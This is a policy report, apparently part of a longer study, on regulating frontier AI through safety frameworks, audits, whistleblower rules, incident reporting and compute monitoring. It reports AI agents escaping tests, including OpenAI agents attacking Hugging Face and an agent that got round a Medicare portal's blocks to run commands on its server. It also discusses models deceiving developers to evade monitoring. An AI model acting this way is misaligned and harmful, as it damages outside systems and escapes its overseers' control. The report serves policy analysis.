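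The evidence is weakest for the last step, in which companies change what they do. OpenAI isolated its tests more strictly and published a policy on disclosing breakouts in 2026, but only after its agents had attacked another company. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Public pressure evidently changed some conduct, but nobody has shown that a published framework would have done so without the attack.

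### Publishing a commitment does not fix its content

Anthropic published one of the first safety frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, and committed to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. It replaced the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies on regular documents called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports, so readers may get more information even though the company has weakened its commitments.

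One defence of the change is that a less careful company might overtake Anthropic if Anthropic paused alone. But a promise to pause is meant to bind a company even when pausing would hurt it, and competition is the most likely reason it would.

SB 53 had taken effect less than two months earlier. Anthropic keeps a separate framework for complying with that law, so its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. A company could still weaken its legal framework in much the same way. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's permission, and the law sets no minimum level of safety for the framework.

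This gives companies a reason to promise little. If one developer promises to stop training any model that can break into a protected network, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures", only the first can clearly break its promise and risk a fine. OpenAI's defence of its ambiguous wording shows how this can work in practice. The European regime is somewhat less vulnerable to this because the Commission can judge whether a framework is adequate as well as whether the company followed it.

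Publication lets outsiders see when a developer backs away from a commitment. Journalists could report Anthropic's change because they could compare two public texts. A government that wanted to require a pause would also know that it could no longer rely on Anthropic to pause voluntarily, but officials would still have to act on that information.

### Auditors and the problem of checking

Outsiders can tell when a company's safety framework is vague, but not whether the company ran the tests it describes, or ran them well. California passed two laws in 2026 to build up a profession that can check this (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency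 and integrity. Governor Gavin Newsom has told state agencies to carry out both laws quickly.

These laws regulate auditors, so they do not by themselves guarantee that a developer will hire one. On 18 November an expert panel convened by Newsom recommended making independent testing compulsory throughout a model's training, development and use. This is still a proposal. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

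The panel also addressed a conflict of interest that is familiar from financial auditing. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories because they want to be invited back. The panel recommended that California license auditors, revoke the licenses of those who lose their independence or expertise, and consider choosing the auditor itself so that a company could not pick a lenient one.

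Starting in 2028, Illinois will test the simpler version, in which the developer hires its own auditor. The auditor will judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. A developer that commits to little in its framework can pass this audit without being especially safe.

Better checking has limits, as a calculation with invented figures illustrates. Suppose outsiders have a 40% chance of noticing that a company has broken its framework, a discovery has a 50% chance of producing serious pressure, and serious pressure changes the company's conduct half the time. Publication then corrects 10% of breaches. If auditors raise the chance of noticing to 80%, it corrects 20%. To correct most breaches, the state would also have to strengthen the pressure, through larger fines or a power to stop the release.

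### Employees who speak up

Employees are the other check on a company's published account, because they can see what it left out. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a danger, or making them sign contracts that would prevent such reports. These employees can report that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, and an employee who wins a case can recover legal fees.

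The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It would not cover an engineer who builds data centres and sees AI agents break out of a test. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The law also leaves out contractors and former employees, whom Newsom's panel recommended protecting.

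California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a breach of the law. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so an engineer who reports a breach of the framework is probably covered. The general law does not protect employees who report conduct that is dangerous but lawful. This is a serious gap because AI development has so few binding rules, and a vaguer framework widens it because fewer dangerous acts count as breaches.

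SB 53's definition of catastrophe also limits its protection for whistleblowers. To be protected, a safety researcher at OpenAI who saw agents escaping before the July attack would have had to argue that they could plausibly injure more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property, or that the company had broken the law. The attack exposed five customer datasets, according to Hugging Face. SB 53 also does not protect whistleblowers who go to journalists.

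California accuses OpenAI of discouraging staff from speaking up about safety, but a court has yet to rule on the claim. If the claim is true, a legal right to speak was not enough to make employees feel free to do so. Illinois will add its own protections, including confidential reporting channels, from January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Whistleblower protection is closer to a no-regret measure than the publication rules are. It places almost no burden on an honest company, however fast AI progresses, and does not depend on predicting which tests will matter. A false report can take up managers' time, but SB 53 protects an external report only when the employee has reasonable cause to believe it.

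### What publication is worth under each forecast

If AI advances slowly, publication should help buyers, researchers and courts, though it may help buyers less than supporters suggest because the laws concentrate on catastrophe. A hospital that reads a Californian transparency report will learn which languages a model supports, what the developer intends it for and whether it might help someone build a weapon, but not necessarily how often the model misreads prescriptions. Researchers gain more because they can compare companies' methods from year to year. Courts gain a dated record of what each company claimed.

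The cost is also limited in the slow scenario, because a company can meet the reporting duty with a "system card", the document about a model's abilities and risks that leading developers already publish at release. But because they already do this, the rule adds less. Its benefit comes mainly from companies that would otherwise publish nothing or stop publishing, and from the penalty for lying. These gains could well exceed the cost of paperwork, but nobody has measured them, so "low-regret" is a safer label than "no-regret".

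In a middling scenario, the record becomes more valuable as it grows, because officials could look back over years of frameworks and audits to see which warnings proved right. They would also have time to correct the rules. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, published by Public.Law, requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model, starting by 1 January 2027. The definition will need attention because only a handful of models exceed the threshold now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

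In the fast scenario, the models that matter most are ones the public never sees, such as those in *AI 2027* that speed up a company's own research. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models.

SB 53 only partly covers models that a company uses internally. A company must publish a report when it "deploys" a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Lending a model to an outside tester doesn't count. A model that only employees use requires no public report, even if it does most of the company's research. The company's framework must describe how it manages the risks of internal use, but this covers general procedures rather than any particular model.

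The state learns more than the public because companies send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their internal-use assessments. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Companies usually send them every three months but can propose a different schedule. Three months is a long interval in this scenario. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, about twice the historical rate, it would bring as much progress as roughly six months did before. The office can use the summaries only if its staff understand the tests and have someone to alert.

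Illinois' audits could cover internal controls, but they begin in 2028, after Lifland expects a superhuman AI researcher to exist. Signatories to the European Code agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold. But most of the AI Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, and lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies to a model that an American company keeps entirely in-house.

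Newsom's panel addressed this gap by recommending that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and that the state be able to limit the use of AI to design AI. The disclosure rule would be less burdensome than the limit, and it would let a government track this computing use in the months when developers otherwise stop publishing.

### Evidence for later policy

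The best general argument for transparency rules is that they give governments the evidence they need to write better rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Governor Newsom's request after he vetoed a stricter bill, called its approach "trust but verify". Under this approach, companies design their own precautions because they know the most about their models, but the state requires them to disclose enough for others to check those precautions.

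Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) apply this to SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*. They call the choice between acting too early and waiting too long an "evidence dilemma". Required disclosure is meant to make waiting less dangerous and to give policymakers more evidence when they act.

Some contributors have a stake in whether disclosure is judged a sufficient first step. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California Report, moved to Anthropic after contributing. One of the advisers moved to OpenAI, and another contributor now works at the state office that receives the reports. They have expertise, and they acknowledge that SB 53 should not be the last word.

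In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that evidence is indispensable, but warn that demanding strong evidence before any regulation leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used the same demand to delay regulation for years. They conclude that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce the evidence, and they list 15 ways to do so. Their argument supports transparency rules, but it also implies that a government that requires disclosure should not treat missing evidence as proof of safety.

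SB 53 is limited as a source of evidence because the companies choose the tests. If a developer never tests whether its model can deceive its overseers, its report will contain no worrying results on that question.

### Disclosure in place of protection

Critics of these laws fear that legislators who have passed a disclosure rule will feel they have dealt with the danger. California's history gives them some support. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to have safety measures in place before training. SB 53 dropped both requirements. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to tech industry lobbying.

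Supporters of the weaker law can answer that the stricter one had already failed, so the realistic alternative was no law at all. If so, the disclosure rules did not replace any protection Californians would otherwise have had. Supporters can also point out that critics thought the shutdown requirement was technically unworkable and harmful to open-source development.

Later events support both sides. In November 2026 Newsom's panel proposed requiring developers to show that they can shut down their models and allowing the state to order an emergency shutdown. So SB 53 did not stop California from considering stronger rules. But the incidents of that summer seem to have prompted the reversal more than anything companies had published under the law. Legislators could act on disclosures before an accident forces them to by using the "if-then" rules that Winter and Bullock suggest, with published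 results as the trigger.

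## Reporting AI incidents to government

SB 53 also requires developers to tell the state when something has gone wrong. These reports are confidential, so the public learns little about them. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, and a near miss is one in which it nearly did.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the basic argument for such rules, which is that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm. A government therefore needs to hear about the harms that occur, whatever its forecast, but the forecast affects which events it most needs to hear about. If AI advances slowly, these are mostly failures of ordinary, widely used products, while if it advances fast, they may be a few strange events inside a few companies.

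### How a report travels in California

Under SB 53, every developer that has trained a model above the compute threshold must report incidents. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that this includes companies with revenue below $500 million, which are exempt from some of the law's other duties.

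A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" has 15 days to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. According to the text CounselStack publishes, the report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the event involved a model in internal use. The developer can amend the report later. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The public can also send reports, but the office only has to review those from developers.

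The law is much vaguer about what happens after a report is filed. The office or the Attorney General may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. Neither has to investigate, warn other developers or alert the people affected. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public gets only a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Because the law covers so few developers, a summary that conceals which company was involved may also have to leave out details that would help other companies avoid the same mistake.

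*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a fuller system. Officials who received a report would consult government specialists, question the developer, order or run further tests, and recommend changes to the rules. Developers that shared information about risks and precautions would receive the same kind of information from other developers, while commercially sensitive details would go only to the government. This is a good incentive to take part, but the companies that stay out may be the ones that most need the warnings. Three of the ten people who wrote the proposal worked at Google DeepMind at the time.

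### What counts as an incident

SB 53's definition, which CounselStack also publishes, covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or copies them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophe happens, on the law's usual test of mass casualties or $1 billion of property damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
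- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

Under California's SB 53, only deception by an AI model counts as an incident before anyone has been harmed. If a thief copied the world's most capable model, its developer would have no duty under the law to report the theft until somebody was hurt. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, a fall in share value doesn't count as property damage.

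The law uses a slightly wider definition of an incident to decide which employees it protects as whistleblowers. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* also counts theft of a model that leads to loss of property. An employee's job could therefore include managing an incident that the company does not have to report.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" "without undue delay". A serious incident is a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports and adds a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which includes cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of the company. Developers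 who sign the Code send a short first report, an update at least every four weeks until the problem is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours, and its definition of an incident now largely follows California's. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 had a broader definition, which would have counted a model acting on its own initiative, or a critical failure of a developer's controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of severe harm.

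| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must someone suffer harm first? | Usually, but not for a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, except when a model deceives its developer | Largely as in California |
| Deadline | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
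| Recipient | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | State officials |

The deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents can fail to notice one for months without breaking any deadline.

### What near-miss reporting did for aviation

Supporters of AI incident reporting often point to aviation, which handles accidents and near misses separately. In the United States, aircraft operators must notify accident investigators immediately of crashes and certain other serious events. Near misses go to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary and confidential scheme. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, funds it, and NASA has run it since 1976.

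The scheme followed a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

At first the FAA collected reports itself. Pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which had no such power, took over. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes, and a pilot who reports an unintentional breach of the rules within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Analysts alert airports, airlines and the FAA to hazards, and anyone can search the reports. The scheme has received about two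 million reports.

Nobody can say how many crashes it prevented, because cockpit warning devices, radar and training improved over the same decades. Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied how American airlines responded to accidents and near misses from 1990 to 2007. They found that airlines became safer after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear sign of danger.

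### Whether AI meets the same conditions

The aviation scheme works partly because so many pilots fly similar aircraft into the same airports that one crew's report may describe a hazard thousands of others will meet. The same is true of AI products in ordinary use, since millions of people use the same few models. Accidents inside AI companies are rarer, but perhaps less rare than the laws assume. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about cybersecurity incidents involving agents that did things their users had not intended.

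Companies also repeat one another's mistakes. Anthropic's models were breaching outside organisations during tests as early as April 2026, and OpenAI's agents did the same in June and July, but Anthropic disclosed its cases only at the end of July. If Anthropic had noticed and reported them in April, OpenAI might have checked its own tests in time. A badly isolated test is dangerous whichever model is in it, so lessons about isolation stay useful longer than lessons about one model, which go out of date quickly because companies replace their models so often.

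Immunity for companies that report is the condition AI regimes most clearly lack. California's SB 53 keeps reports confidential, but nothing in its reporting section stops the state from using a report against the company that sent it. After California's lawsuit against OpenAI, company lawyers will probably advise reporting only what the law plainly requires.

Australia is considering a protection closer to aviation's. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a parliamentary committee wants to stop regulators from penalising a company using information it had to give certain authorities. Regulators could still impose penalties for what they found through independent investigations. This would encourage early reports without excusing the conduct, though it may be hard to prove that an investigation didn't start from the report. The government is also considering tougher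 criminal law for serious misconduct, which could make companies more reluctant to report unless it defines that misconduct carefully.

AI has no obvious equivalent of NASA. Kolt and colleagues say that a government recipient should be able to protect secrets, understand technical reports, act on them with legal authority, and remain independent. NASA had the expertise but no authority over pilots, and pilots trusted it partly for that reason. For AI, a testing body could receive reports of near misses while a separate regulator handles serious harm. Britain could divide the work this way if Parliament creates the new regulator, separate from AISI, that a House of Commons committee called for in November 2026. The committee listed the lack of compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses among ten critical weaknesses in British safeguards, according to the Society for Computers and Law's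 *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

### What voluntary databases can and can't show

Researchers have collected reports of AI incidents for years without any legal duty to do so. Volunteers and editors at the best-known collection, the AI Incident Database, gather reports, mostly news stories, and group those about the same event. Kolt and colleagues counted more than 2,000 reports in it by 2024. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger monitor that uses software to find and group news articles. The OECD distinguishes incidents from "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm.

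These collections are useful for finding examples. A hospital that plans to buy a chatbot can look up how similar chatbots have failed. They are much less useful for measuring danger, because they contain only incidents that somebody noticed and, usually, that a journalist chose to write about. Reports can also be grouped wrongly, so that one event is counted twice or two events are counted as one. Kolt and colleagues add that such databases don't track near misses or vulnerabilities, and focus comparatively little on catastrophic risks.

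They also lack data on how often people use the systems. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. If AI use doubled in 2024, incidents per use fell by about 22%. If use grew by a quarter, incidents per use rose by about 25%. The database can't show which happened, and part of the increase may come from journalists taking more interest in AI.

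Aviation's near-miss reports have a similar weakness. They are voluntary, so analysts can't use them to work out how common a problem is. Aviation authorities can calculate accident rates only because they also record flights and flying hours. A government that wanted comparable rates for AI would have to make hospitals, banks or developers report how much they use a system as well as how often it fails.

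### The Medicare breach

The first known case of an AI agent breaking into an Australian government system tested several parts of the reporting process. On 18 June 2026, US time, an experimental OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it tried a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked some of its requests, but it found a way around the blocks. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. According to OpenAI's later email, the agent could run commands on the server, read parts of its program files and create a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

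Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of messages that the government released in November:

| Date (Australia) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of billions of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public | 83 |
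| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and had learned that it was better to pass on partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

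SB 53 would almost certainly not have required a report. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. New York's law wasn't in force, and probably wouldn't have required a report if it had been. The EU's Code is the most likely of the three to apply, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is injured. But officials would have had to decide whether this breach was serious, and whether the AI Act applied to an unreleased model that attacked a computer in Australia.

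Assuming the breach qualified under all three rules and OpenAI learned of it on 12 August, the company would have had to report it by 15 August under New York's rule, 17 August under the Code and 27 August under California's, instead of on 10 September. The strictest deadline would have brought the report forward by 26 days. None would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach or required it to tell Services Australia. The reports would have gone to officials in New York, Brussels or California, who might not have passed them on. Australia had no rule of its own. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged in parliament that they could choose whether to notify anyone.

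A later incident suggests that detection matters more than the deadline. By October OpenAI was monitoring its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unauthorised contact with the internet. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this allowed the company to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours.

### One definition can't serve both forecasts

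In the slow scenario, governments would learn most from harms that are common and fairly small. CSET recommends that agencies which already oversee fields such as aviation, finance and health care try out reporting tools before Congress makes reporting compulsory. The agencies would set thresholds for severity, scale and frequency, so that minor faults, such as an AI causing a printer jam, need not be reported, and would review the requirements about every six months. Much of the information would have to come from the hospitals and banks that use AI, since developers don't see most of what happens there. Speed would matter little, because a medical regulator could learn which software misreads prescriptions from a year of reports even if each arrived a month late.

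In the fast scenario, the most important incidents are near misses inside a few companies. A useful definition would cover a model entering a system without permission, evading its developer's monitoring or copying itself elsewhere, whether or not anyone was harmed. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports a similar proposal from OpenAI, which wants the state to require monitoring, during training and evaluation, for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would have caught the Medicare breach, and it would add a duty to detect incidents, which a reporting deadline alone doesn't. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, SB 53 didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face either, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law,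 called that a mistake.

A fifteen-day deadline may also be too long in this scenario. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, fifteen days would bring as much progress as about a month did before. More importantly, a faulty test environment can keep running while the developer prepares its report, and other companies may be running similar tests. A first notice within a day or two, followed by the details, would be more useful. Developers might find this hard if they had to establish the facts first, but the Californian and European rules already let them correct or add to a report later.

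If a government covered everything with one broad definition, important reports might get lost. Suppose, with invented figures, that an office can read 2,500 reports a year and receives 10,000 about ordinary products and 20 about models escaping from tests. If the staff choose at random, they will read about five of the 20. Sorting reports by the harm done would make this worse, because most escapes do little harm. Services Australia marked the Medicare breach as "low" in impact, which fairly described the damage. Its staff handled the email as a weakness in an old website, and no one told the AI Safety Institute for nine days, until a minister's office asked about it. The portal had to be repaired, but AI researchers would have been more interested in why the agent ignored the refusals.

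Two channels would avoid most of this. Existing regulators could collect reports of harm in their own fields, and a few technical specialists could receive reports of near misses from developers. The near-miss channel would be cheap to run because it would need few staff. In the slow scenario, they might have little to do, and the government would lose a few salaries. The harm channel would cost more because thousands of hospitals and firms would have to fill in forms. It is low-regret if it extends their existing reporting and sets thresholds that exclude trivial cases. A separate national system for reporting every AI error could easily cost more than its findings were worth.

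### Costs and silences

For developers, finding incidents costs more than reporting them. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day, a rate of over $180 million a year, to search about 50 petabytes of records for past incidents with around 7,000 dedicated processors. This was an unusually large search of old records, and a smaller company would have fewer runs to check. Monitoring tests as they happen should also cost less than searching for incidents months later, but estimates of the paperwork still leave out the main expense of a strict reporting regime. Companies would also benefit from this spending, since they have their own reasons to know when an agent breaks out.

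A broad reporting duty with heavy fines would give companies a reason to report even trivial events, because an unnecessary report is safer than a missing one. That problem calls for clear thresholds for what must be reported. A narrow duty without protection from lawsuits would encourage companies to stay silent about doubtful cases, which calls for limits on how reports can be used. Both remedies depend on the government having competent staff to read the reports.

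Officials may also have reasons to keep quiet. In September the head of information security at Services Australia told someone in the government services minister's office that he would seek an agreement barring OpenAI from publishing anything about the breach without both sides' consent. That may have been sensible while the portal was being repaired. But a system that lets the company and the affected agency decide together what others may hear would not have helped TWA's pilots.

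The Australian government says it will introduce legislation in 2027 requiring AI companies to report incidents rapidly to a new regulator. It has also accepted a review's recommendation to explore protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet defined an "incident" or said how quickly companies must report one. If the government chooses a definition based on serious harm, as California did, the breach that prompted the proposed law would probably not count as an incident.

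## Reporting and monitoring computing power

The three American state laws and the EU's AI Act use training compute to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. Under compute monitoring, governments also collect information about the computing power itself, to find out who could train the most capable models and who is doing so.

Compute attracts regulators because it is physical, which makes it harder to hide than an algorithm. Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, which run for weeks or months in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. Officials can estimate how much compute a developer has used from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Nvidia sells most of the chips, and their manufacturers depend on printing machines from the Dutch company ASML, so a government can learn a lot from a few companies' sales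 records. Developers also know roughly how much compute a training run will take before they start it, and so before anyone can test what the model can do.

Governments can use compute in three ways, listed here from the cheapest to the most intrusive:

- **Reporting large training runs:** developers tell a government office when they train, or plan to train, a model above a compute threshold.
- **Customer checks:** companies that supply or rent out computing power find out who is using it.
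- **Chip tracking:** chips or their owners regularly confirm where the chips are.

### The American reporting rule

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required the Commerce Department to collect information from the developers of the most powerful models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The department sent these companies a compulsory survey in January 2024. That September its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024).

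The proposal would have required companies and individuals in the United States to notify BIS if they trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, acquired a cluster of closely connected machines with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations a second, or planned to do either within six months. A cluster at that threshold would need roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It would complete 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed, or about five weeks at a more realistic third of that speed.

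Companies would have notified BIS by email once a quarter. BIS would then have sent questions, which had to cover a company's training plans, who held the model's weights, how the company protected them from theft, and the results of any tests for dangerous abilities. The company would have had 30 days to answer and 14 days to correct any incomplete answers. Companies with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before they could stop.

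AI companies accepted the basic idea during the consultation, according to Winter and Bullock, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the reports' content and frequency. Some conservatives objected to using a defence law for this purpose. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the department eventually abandoned the proposal. Winter and Bullock write that the government had been collecting information under the proposed rule, but a proposed rule is not binding, and BIS says its information came from the 2024 survey.

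### Whether the burden was one email

Winter and Bullock's estimate that about five companies would each send one email every few months leaves out the work that follows each email. BIS expected companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the scheme. If five companies each sent four emails a year, that would be 250 hours of work per email and 1,000 hours a year per company, about half of one full-time job.

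Their conclusion still holds after the correction. If an hour of staff time costs $200, the scheme would cost companies $1 million a year in total. A one in a thousand chance each year of preventing $1 billion of damage would be worth that much. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above its thresholds, all of them large technology firms, so five was a reasonable guess.

The 5,000 hours don't cover the salaries of the officials who would write the questions and read the answers, or the risk of a leak. One office would hold details of every leading American developer's security, which would make it an obvious target for spies.

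### The European threshold

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is in force, but it only creates a presumption of systemic risk, so a developer may argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence, such as its abilities or number of users, and can change the threshold without a new law. The American proposal let officials update the threshold but gave them no way to cover a smaller model that worried them.

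Winter and Bullock point out that the Act regulates models, which the Commission can't change. It is often unclear whether a company that modifies an existing model has made a new one, with all the duties that follow, or only a new version. A developer who keeps training an old model therefore can't always tell which rules apply.

### Checking who uses the chips

A developer who wants to avoid notice may not report how much computing power it uses. But if it rents chips instead of buying them, the rental company knows who is paying and how much they use.

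In November 2026 the United States introduced customer checks of this kind, but to enforce export controls. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop foreign companies from getting round restrictions on advanced chips by renting them in third countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives a company from China or another restricted country access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppliers must also keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them.

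Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the rule also covers customers who train or provide models for companies from restricted countries. Using these customers as middlemen therefore doesn't avoid the rule. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that suppliers must treat a refusal to provide customer information as a warning sign.

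These checks are much more burdensome than the abandoned reporting rule because they involve chip suppliers and data centres around the world. They are also designed to find only one kind of customer. A criminal group in a friendly country could rent the same chips to train a model for cyberattacks, and under these checks nobody would have to tell the American government.

### Tracking the chips

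Customer checks on data centres miss smuggled chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a smuggling trade worth billions, in which vendors openly sell restricted H100s at a market in Shenzhen. Nvidia told reporters in October 2026 that the smuggled share was insignificant.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require companies to verify the location of advanced chips sent abroad. They could use site inspections, sworn statements or "pings", according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). In one version of pinging, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres of cable away. A smuggler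 can delay the reply but can't speed it up. Engineers have demonstrated such checks on H100 chips, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary. In September 2026 CSET concluded that pinging was the cheapest of the three options.

The chip industry's trade association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. It is easier to believe because Nvidia later announced, at the end of November, that specialist AI cloud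 companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for government audits.

The bill gained support that month because of Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under criminal investigation for suspected smuggling. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. By 11 November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to include all three in the final text, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to vote, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

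An earlier version of the Chip Security Act would have required location checks within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. Officials would then have had a year to study additional mechanisms, including "workload verification" (checking what a chip is being used to compute). The Commerce Department could later have required some of these.

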